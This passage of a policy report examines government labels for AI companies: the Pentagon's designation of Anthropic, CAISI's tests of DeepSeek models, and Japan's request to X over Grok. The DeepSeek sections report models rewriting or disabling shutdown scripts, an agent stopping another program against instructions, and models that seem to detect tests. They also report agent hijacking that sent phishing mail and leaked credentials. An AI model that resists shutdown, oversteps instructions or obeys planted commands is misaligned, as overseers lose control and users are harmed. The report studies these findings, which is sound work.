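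The Pentagon's main reason was about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

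Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed with a post that barred any company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The legal documents came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memorandum dated March 2 justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

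Michael argued in the memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, and that it had demanded a role in approving military operations. The second claim referred to a December 2025 meeting at which, according to Michael, Anthropic had said that the Pentagon would need to call it for permission if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. He also objected that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

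The formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. But by then customers had had five days to react to the defence secretary's post, which appeared to forbid defence contractors from buying anything from Anthropic.

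### Two laws and opposite rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It won one challenge and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 (from 2010) | Section 4713 (from 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
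| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for its information technology |
| Whom it must notify | Committees of Congress | The supplier, before acting unless the need is urgent |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the government, September 25, 2026, by 2 to 1 |

Under the first law, Judge Lin found that nobody had shown that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. By the time of her ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models after delivering them, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, and the evidence for that was mostly the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against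 Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing before acting.

The D.C. Circuit applied the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority held that this amounts to "manipulating" a product whatever the motive, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

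The judges disagreed about how much the refusals mattered. In the best-known incident, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied.

A broad reading of "manipulate" could cover many ordinary suppliers. The National Law Review's example is an online software company that can cut off customers for not paying, and could therefore "deny" the government its product. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malice that come before it in the law. If the majority is right, observers can learn little from the label about whether a supplier is dangerous, because a careful company with firm terms could receive it as easily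 as a treacherous one.

Both courts also had to decide whether the Pentagon had acted because of what Anthropic said or because of what it refused to sign, and they reached opposite answers from the same history. Lin reasoned that the usage limits could not explain the sudden loss of trust, because they had been in place for two years while officials praised the company and gave it clearances. Lin therefore attributed the change to the public argument, which was new. The appeals court majority reasoned that Anthropic had called for AI safety rules for years without punishment and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company's articles appeared. It attributed the change to Anthropic's refusal of a clause that the Pentagon considered essential.

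The refusal and the publicity came in the same few weeks, so the timing fits both accounts. Lin's account has more support in what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth called the company arrogant and sanctimonious, and Michael cited its conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown. But the Pentagon had little reason to care about the publicity without the refusal, and Hegseth's deadline addressed the refusal.

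The government argued in its court papers that Anthropic might secretly alter its models to suit its own moral views, whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to concede that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the clause. If so, the label only appeared to depend on Anthropic's conduct, and its q was much lower than Hegseth's ultimatum suggested.

Michael has since implied the opposite. On November 20 he told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because of what its terms forbid, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He gave battlefield management and weapons development as examples. Those are much broader than the two uses Anthropic refused to allow in the negotiations.

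The ban remains in force. The appeals court refused in April to suspend it during the case, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supplies during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lin had already blocked the wider federal ban, so Anthropic could keep working with civilian agencies, and contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

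On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Samuel Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

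### Anthropic's terms and sales

Anthropic did not change the two terms. It had made all its concessions earlier, when it agreed in private talks to drop most of its other limits. The company was under pressure then too, because it stood to lose a contract, but nobody had yet threatened to label it.

Anthropic kept growing after the designation. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a share sale. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion on Nasdaq in November, the most any company has raised by going public. The shares sold at $83 and closed their first day at $97.17.

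Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon should have simply ended its contract, because the designation branded the company a threat to national security. The appeals court was sceptical. It pointed to the company's growth, including a reported valuation of more than $900 billion, and said that ending the contract for the same reasons would have harmed its reputation as much.

In court, Anthropic forecast billions in lost revenue, including 50 to 100% of its sales to defence contractors and similar customers. Lin's injunction in March blocked most of the government's measures, so the forecast was never properly tested. Even if Anthropic did lose billions, the loss would be hard to detect because its annualised revenue rose by $33 billion. A better test would compare its sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no defence work, but Anthropic has not published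 those figures.

The Pentagon also had little direct leverage over the company. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The company therefore depended far less on federal contracts than the contractors in Liu's study of soft law. In the cost model, H was small compared with what Anthropic thought it would lose by giving in. The company told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

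Michael's November interview is a small test of whether repeating the label still matters to investors. He spoke the day after the shares began trading, and by that morning they had fallen to about $87.63 before the market opened, roughly 10% below the previous close. But the shares were already sliding towards their offer price, the prospectus had described the designation weeks before, and a drop after a large first-day gain is common, so his remarks may not have contributed to the drop.

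### What the Pentagon and rival developers did

The ban reduced the Pentagon's use of Claude. By the middle of June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026), and it promised never again to rely on a single AI provider. But it did not treat Claude as dangerous. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Other agencies wanted Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it in April. Customers judging how seriously to take the label could see that parts of the government were ignoring it.

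OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in a message to staff that soon leaked. But the limits OpenAI later published resemble those Anthropic had defended. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

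The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that kept the right to interpret them and argued about them in public. OpenAI's statement that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone fits this explanation. Alternatively, OpenAI's limits may only restate what the law already forbids, in which case they would no longer apply if the law changed. The wording of the contracts would settle the question, but the public has only OpenAI's description of them. Either way, the designation did not establish that the Pentagon refuses to buy from developers that limit military use. A rival that wanted to avoid the same label had at least as much reason to keep its disagreements private as to drop its limits.

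### Status, notice and the ban

These two cases do not support the cost model's prediction that conduct-based labels change developers more than status-based ones. Alibaba and Baidu had nothing obvious to change, and Anthropic had a single clause to sign, but none of them is known to have done what might have satisfied the Pentagon. A clear way to get the label removed is probably necessary for a label to work, but it is not enough when the labelled conduct is central to a company's identity or marketing. Anthropic had presented itself as the developer that takes safety seriously, so giving up its limits under a public ultimatum could have driven away customers and staff as well as compromised its principles.

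The reason for the label mattered more in court. Anthropic could argue that the government had punished it for speaking, and one judge agreed. A Chinese company listed for its affiliations has to dispute the facts behind the listing, and the Pentagon can replace those with others, as Hesai found. Labels based on status may therefore be easier for a government to defend, even though they give the company less reason to improve.

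Neither procedure gave companies the kind of useful notice that the EU gave governments before publishing its tax blacklist. Apart from the accidental warning in February, the Chinese companies learned the official reasons for their designation when the Pentagon published them, and Alibaba complains that it never had a chance to explain its position. Anthropic received a three-day ultimatum after months of talks, but the President acted before it expired.

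The formal notice came after the decision. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials told the appeals court in October that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext". The court had accepted the delay because of urgent need during military operations. Whoever is right about the law, a hearing held after the defence secretary has called a decision "final" is unlikely to persuade a company that changing its conduct would help.

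The bans had their largest effects on third parties. Lobbying firms dropped Chinese clients when keeping them could mean losing American ones. Federal agencies blocked Claude within hours of the President's order, and defence contractors began reviewing their use of it. According to the National Law Review, some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely because they cannot separate Pentagon work from ordinary office work. All of these parties had contracts or jobs at stake, so they had reason to react whether or not they believed the accusation. Reactions to the label alone were smaller or, like the fall in Tencent's share price, hard to separate from reactions to the coming ban.

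How well the two designations worked therefore depends on what officials wanted. The bans did much to keep Chinese companies and Anthropic out of military supply chains, which labels alone probably would not have done. But they did not get Anthropic to let the military use Claude without limits. Anthropic kept the same two limits, and the military ended up with less access to Claude than before.

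## US government test reports on DeepSeek

CAISI's test reports are not binding and grade a model's performance, so they are a better place than either Pentagon designation to look for a label that improves conduct without a penalty. CAISI has published two reports on DeepSeek. The company's cheap R1 model wiped $1 trillion off American share values in January 2025, according to the Hindustan Times article *China is having another AI moment*.

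### The first report

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's report of September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI had to evaluate Chinese models. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because the company publishes its models' parameters.

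The most serious findings concerned security. Many businesses use models as agents, which read emails or files and act on them. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email or file so that the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which is wording a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

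CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This ratio makes a small difference look large. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 followed the party line in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. An English-speaking customer might never notice this, but hijacking is a much greater concern for a customer whose agent reads email from strangers.

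CAISI found that one American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's best model at a 35% lower cost on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the tests as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests measured how DeepSeek's models behaved, but Lutnick focused on the company's nationality, which gave DeepSeek less reason to expect that better results would earn it a better label. Outside the United States, his warning about foreign AI is also an argument against buying American models.

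### The second report

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its test results on May 1. This time CAISI did not use the word "adversary" and covered only capability and cost.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | V4 Pro |
| Capability | Best American model ahead on almost every benchmark | About eight months behind the best American models |
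| Cost | An American model 35% cheaper on average | DeepSeek cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| Hijacking and jailbreaking | Far weaker than American models | Not covered |
| Party narratives | Four times as many as American models | Not covered |

For the cost comparison, CAISI looked for American models that were not much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and not much more expensive per unit of text. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. CAISI made this a key finding, which suggests it was not trying only to discredit DeepSeek.

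The eight-month figure comes from a method developed for school exams, called item response theory. CAISI treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

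DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with CAISI. On competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public tests, even by accident, but not on private ones. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results.

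The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI's estimate might have a political agenda behind it, and cited an independent index from Artificial Analysis on which the gap between American and Chinese models had stayed roughly constant. But Hindustan Times reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which supports CAISI's estimate. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a smaller gap of four to seven months, but only on hacking tasks. That gap had previously been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI's estimate of the size of the gap therefore looks sound, but whether the gap is widening remains in dispute.

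The lack of a security section in the May report matters more for DeepSeek's incentives. Customers who had read about hijacking in the September report could not learn from the May one whether DeepSeek had fixed the problem, so DeepSeek got no credit for any fix it had made.

CAISI gave such credit to another Chinese developer. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reports that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and that it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The model also refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to help build a working attack when the task did not sound malicious, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

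CAISI also tested two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese, where it agreed with about 26% of party talking points, but much less censored in English, where it agreed with 7%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the later model's hacking skills were well below those of the best American models.

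### What users did

DeepSeek was growing fast before CAISI tested it. According to NIST, downloads of its models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. After that, the best public record is data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to models from many companies. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analysed a year of this data, and The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gives the shares for October.

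| When | DeepSeek's position on OpenRouter | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Among the top three developers | R1 release in January |
| March 2026 | Seventh | First CAISI report in September 2025 |
| June 2026 | First, with 18 to 24% of usage | V4 release in late April, second CAISI report on May 1 |
| October 5–11, 2026 | First, with 24.5% of usage | DeepSeek's price rise in August |

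DeepSeek's models were processing 100 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in a week by about the start of December, more than the next nine models on the platform combined, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

DeepSeek probably fell to seventh place after the first report because newer models from other companies, including Chinese ones, were more attractive, not because of the label. Despite Lutnick's warning, users did not turn away from Chinese models in general. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the Chinese share averaged 11% in 2025 and stayed above 30% every week from February 8, 2026. xAI's Grok also led the platform from September to November 2025. DeepSeek returned to first place after it launched V4, but the second CAISI report came out so soon after the launch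 that nobody can separate their effects.

Price explains most of the growth. Lindy, an American startup, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and said this saved it millions. In October DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports that customers kept coming even after DeepSeek raised its prices sharply in August.

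Washington's harsher measures may also have helped. Some experts told Geo News that demand for GLM-5.2 rose in June 2026, when the export control led Anthropic to switch off two models and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 (*Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). DeepSeek reached first place in the same month. Foreign developers had just seen that they could lose access to American models overnight, and a security report about a Chinese model does not reduce that risk.

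A congressional investigation also found that American companies chose Chinese models for their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The committees compared their findings with the House intelligence committee's 2012 warning about the Chinese network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

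OpenRouter is a poor guide to the most cautious buyers, though, because many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The customers most likely to read a CAISI report are banks and security firms, and Geo News reports that worries about data security have limited the use of Chinese models in such industries. CAISI's findings may have added to those worries, but these customers had other reasons to stay away. The committees also found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it and build it into a product without naming its origin, so the product's users may never see a label on the original.

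In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, Australia barred it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. These restrictions came months before the first CAISI report and mostly concerned how the app handled personal data. They do not affect businesses that run DeepSeek's models on their own computers or buy access from another company. More than 40 providers offer V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter. The restrictions therefore explain little about the usage figures, and a fall in the app's users would be poor evidence that CAISI's reports had worked.

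### What DeepSeek changed

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published an assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned for a fee agreed in advance. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

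Concordia found the August version substantially safer than its predecessor. The model was less willing to attempt persuasion on harmful topics, though still more willing than its rivals, and its covert manipulation was easier to spot. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best models in all five areas. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100. In tests of whether it would accept being switched off, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases. With additional guardrails, it did so in 12% of cases, and its resistance to jailbreaks improved by 18 to 47 points.

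These guardrails protect people who use the model through a service that includes them, but not people who run the downloaded model without them. CAISI's tests would also miss them, because CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. It cautions that the developers' own services could give different results. In its July tests of safeguards, CAISI compared these models, without added protections, with American ones that had their developers' protections switched on. That comparison is fair for a business that plans to run DeepSeek's model itself without adding guardrails, but it could make DeepSeek's own service look less safe than it is.

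Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a later model, V4.1 Flash-1017, without funding or private access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several of 34 tests, including ones involving blackmail and dangerous tools. It disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that a shutdown was coming, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In another test, it violated instructions by stopping a different agent's program to free up memory. The 39% is close to Concordia's 40%, but the two groups tested different models and may have set up their tests differently.

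Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise when they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave worse in normal use, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. But the unpaid tester also found progress, which makes it less likely that Concordia exaggerated the improvement to please its client.

### Whether the reports caused the change

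The timing of the CAISI reports does not fit DeepSeek's improvement well. If the September 2025 report had pushed DeepSeek to act, V4 Pro should have shown it seven months later. Yet *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle, and Concordia measured the model's large improvement between its April and August versions. The only CAISI report on DeepSeek from those months did not cover security. The July report on GLM-5.2 might have embarrassed DeepSeek by praising a rival, but it came only about five weeks before the August version. Safety work can take longer than seven months, so DeepSeek may still have been responding to the first report.

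DeepSeek's best-documented safety gains concern blackmail, manipulation and shutdown, which CAISI had not raised. In 2025 CAISI criticised DeepSeek's models for being vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking and for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives. Jailbreaks still greatly reduced the August model's safety scores, and Concordia's summary does not mention tests of party narratives. Fangcun found that the newest model could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Nobody has published a rerun of CAISI's 2025 security tests on the newer models, and only that would show whether DeepSeek fixed the faults CAISI named.

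Censorship is a special case because Chinese law requires developers to follow content rules at home. Kimi K2's low censorship figure in English suggests that a Chinese developer could satisfy CAISI on censorship for foreign users while still censoring in Chinese. DeepSeek may have seen no commercial reason to censor less abroad.

Regulation may explain more. Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. That rule applied when CAISI found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak, and it mostly concerns banned content, so it alone cannot account for the 2026 improvement. European rules match the Concordia assessment better. "Systemic risk" is a term in the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's code of practice lists hacking, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. The European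 AI Office had also chosen Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators. DeepSeek may have wanted evidence that European customers or officials would accept, though it has not confirmed this.

Customers could also have demanded safer models. DeepSeek raised its prices in the month it released the safer version, as a company seeking business clients might. But use of the weaker version had already soared in June, so most users were not insisting on better safeguards.

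Other Chinese developers took similar steps. In November 2026 Tencent had Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, test its Hy4 model before release. Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to finish safety tests and security work, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had published a report on Z.ai's previous model, but none of the reports described here covers Tencent. When labelled and unlabelled companies take the same step at about the same time, a shared cause is more likely than the label. CAISI's reports might still have influenced Tencent indirectly if the step spread from one company to another, as safety improvements did among workplaces near one that OSHA had named. There is no direct evidence of this.

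Press coverage is harder to separate from these other pressures. By late 2026 journalists in many countries were writing about agents that escaped human control, and Reuters described the same worry in China. That worry is closer to what Concordia and Fangcun tested than anything in CAISI's reports. FAR.AI's criticism was also public, and it concerned the model that DeepSeek then improved.

DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun's results, or when the South China Morning Post asked about Concordia's. The terms it accepted are some evidence of its motives. A developer that expected bad results would have more to lose by giving up its veto, so accepting those terms is a credible signal, in Spence's sense, that DeepSeek expected good ones. But DeepSeek could choose when to be tested. It paid for a test of the August version, which it had reason to think was better, with the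 weaker April version as the baseline. CAISI's reports were probably a minor influence at most, as one of many public criticisms that made an outside test worth paying for.

### A tester that also promotes American AI

The reports can be useful even if DeepSeek ignored them. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued in a letter to the White House that CAISI's research lets businesses and developers avoid unsafe Chinese models. A business could also keep using DeepSeek's cheap model but not let it read email from strangers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. This would inform buyers before they commit to a model, but it would leave little time for private tests like those that revealed V4 Pro's weaknesses.

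But readers have reasons to doubt CAISI's impartiality. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) said CAISI's focus areas include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and protecting it from adversaries. MeriTalk noted that CAISI's 2025 comparison left out Grok, an American model that had produced misinformation and hateful language. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates the think tank's proposal, and its Chinese introduction dismisses talk of security threats as lobbying for the suppression of China. Foreign buyers who think CAISI would criticise any Chinese model will learn nothing from its criticism.

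CAISI's record since 2025 should somewhat reassure those who suspect it of favoring American models. It reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. It also tested Kimi K3 jointly with a British institute that does not share its task of promoting American AI. Anyone can download these models and test them again, which is much harder with closed American models, but outsiders cannot check CAISI's results on its private benchmarks.

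Officials then weakened the pressure that these reports put on developers. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's order on classified testing. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July. By November the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings. A Chinese developer that has improved its models can no longer count on an official report to show it. DeepSeek's safer version got its better grade from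 a tester that DeepSeek paid.

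## Naming companies as a regulator's tool in Japan and China

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's help to test them. A government that wants to investigate a closed service such as ChatGPT has to ask the company for information. In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law that lets officials request information but not punish companies that refuse. Many commentators expected the government to make up for the lack of penalties by publicly naming companies that misbehaved. Less than 15 months after the law took full effect on September 1, 2025, a government panel proposed adding penalties.

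### What Article 16 allows

The law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, is mainly meant to get more people in Japan to use AI. According to a Cabinet Office summary (November 2025), Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many of its people are anxious about it. Article 16, which covers investigations, requires the government to analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate uses of AI infringe people's rights, and to consider countermeasures (official English text in Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). Based on the results, the government gives guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and "other people", or takes "other necessary measures". The article does not mention publishing a company's name.

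The belief that Japan's AI Act lets the government name and shame companies seems to come from news reports written before parliament passed it. On January 20, 2025, Jiji Press reported in *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025) that officials planned to let the state publish the names of businesses behind serious abuses, without penalties or orders to improve. When the cabinet sent the bill to parliament on February 28, Jiji Press reported that it contained such a provision.

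Lawyers and policy analysts have described the Act differently. FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls its enforcement "name and shame", but relies on Japanese news reports and says only that the government would probably have the authority to do this. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says outright that the government may disclose a violator's name when it thinks this necessary. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) summarises Article 16 as covering investigation, analysis and guidance.

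The government's explanation supports the narrower reading. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office prepared an article-by-article briefing on the draft bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. The Cabinet Office interpreted the last part of Article 16 as covering public warnings about cases that may infringe people's rights, work on policies to promote AI, and reviews of existing rules. The briefing does not mention naming companies. Officials may have dropped the plan that Jiji reported, or may have thought the general wording covered it.

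The Act therefore gives the government no express power to name a company, but does not forbid it. A warning about a harmful service would be of little use if it did not identify the service, so officials could probably name a company to protect its users. They would find it harder to justify naming one as punishment for ignoring advice. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat anyone worse for declining their guidance, and a company could argue that hostile publicity counts as worse treatment.

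Under Article 7 of the Act, businesses that develop, provide or use AI products "must cooperate" with the government's measures. FPF describes this as a duty only to "endeavor" to cooperate, but the official translation uses that weaker wording for research institutes. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) notes that Article 7 is in effect the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies. A company that refuses to answer officials may be breaking the law, but the Act sets no consequence for doing so.

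### Why publicity might work in Japan

FPF argues that Japanese business culture highly values corporate reputation, so being publicly identified as irresponsible could be a powerful deterrent, but it offers no measurements. The argument is most plausible for a Japanese company whose customers, lenders and recruits all read the same newspapers. But the services that worried Japanese officials in 2026 came mostly from American companies, which would lose only part of their business if Japanese users turned against them. That part is large for some of them, including X, Elon Musk's social network, whose biggest overseas market is Japan.

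Publicity could also cost a company money in court. According to Law.asia, judges may increasingly treat compliance with Japan's voluntary AI guidelines as evidence that a company took reasonable care. An official warning that a service lacked safeguards would then help anyone suing its provider for damages, even if customers ignored the warning. This prediction about judges would take years of cases to test.

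The studies of named companies in other industries found the strongest responses where customers or workers could punish the company, but they did not cover Japan.

### The request to X

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI provides on X, to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Governments from Malaysia to Italy protested, and Grok's image tools soon came with some restrictions and a paywall. In the week of January 12, xAI announced that it was blocking users from creating sexualised images of real people.

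The Straits Times' *Musk’s Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images* reports that Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister responsible for economic security and AI strategy, held a news conference on January 16. She said the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards and reduce the output of sexualised images. The office had also sent X written questions about how it would prevent images that violated people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their likeness. She said people could still create the sexualised images, and that "all possibilities, including legal steps, are on the table" if nothing improved.

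Onoda came close to labeling a product when she named it and said publicly that it still had a specific fault, though a request alone is not a label. The AI Promotion Act gave her little power to back up her threat. The Cabinet Office was discussing possible measures with the justice and communications ministries and the police, so any legal steps would probably have relied on other laws. She also softened the criticism by saying that the fault did not lie in AI itself, which she compared to a knife that people can use to cook or to hurt someone.

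Japan's statement is unlikely to have caused xAI's main restriction, because xAI had announced the restriction days earlier. The Cabinet Office may have sent its request before Onoda spoke about it, but other governments were applying much more pressure at the same time. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok, which immediately lost users there. Canada, California, France and the European Union were investigating it, which could lead to penalties.

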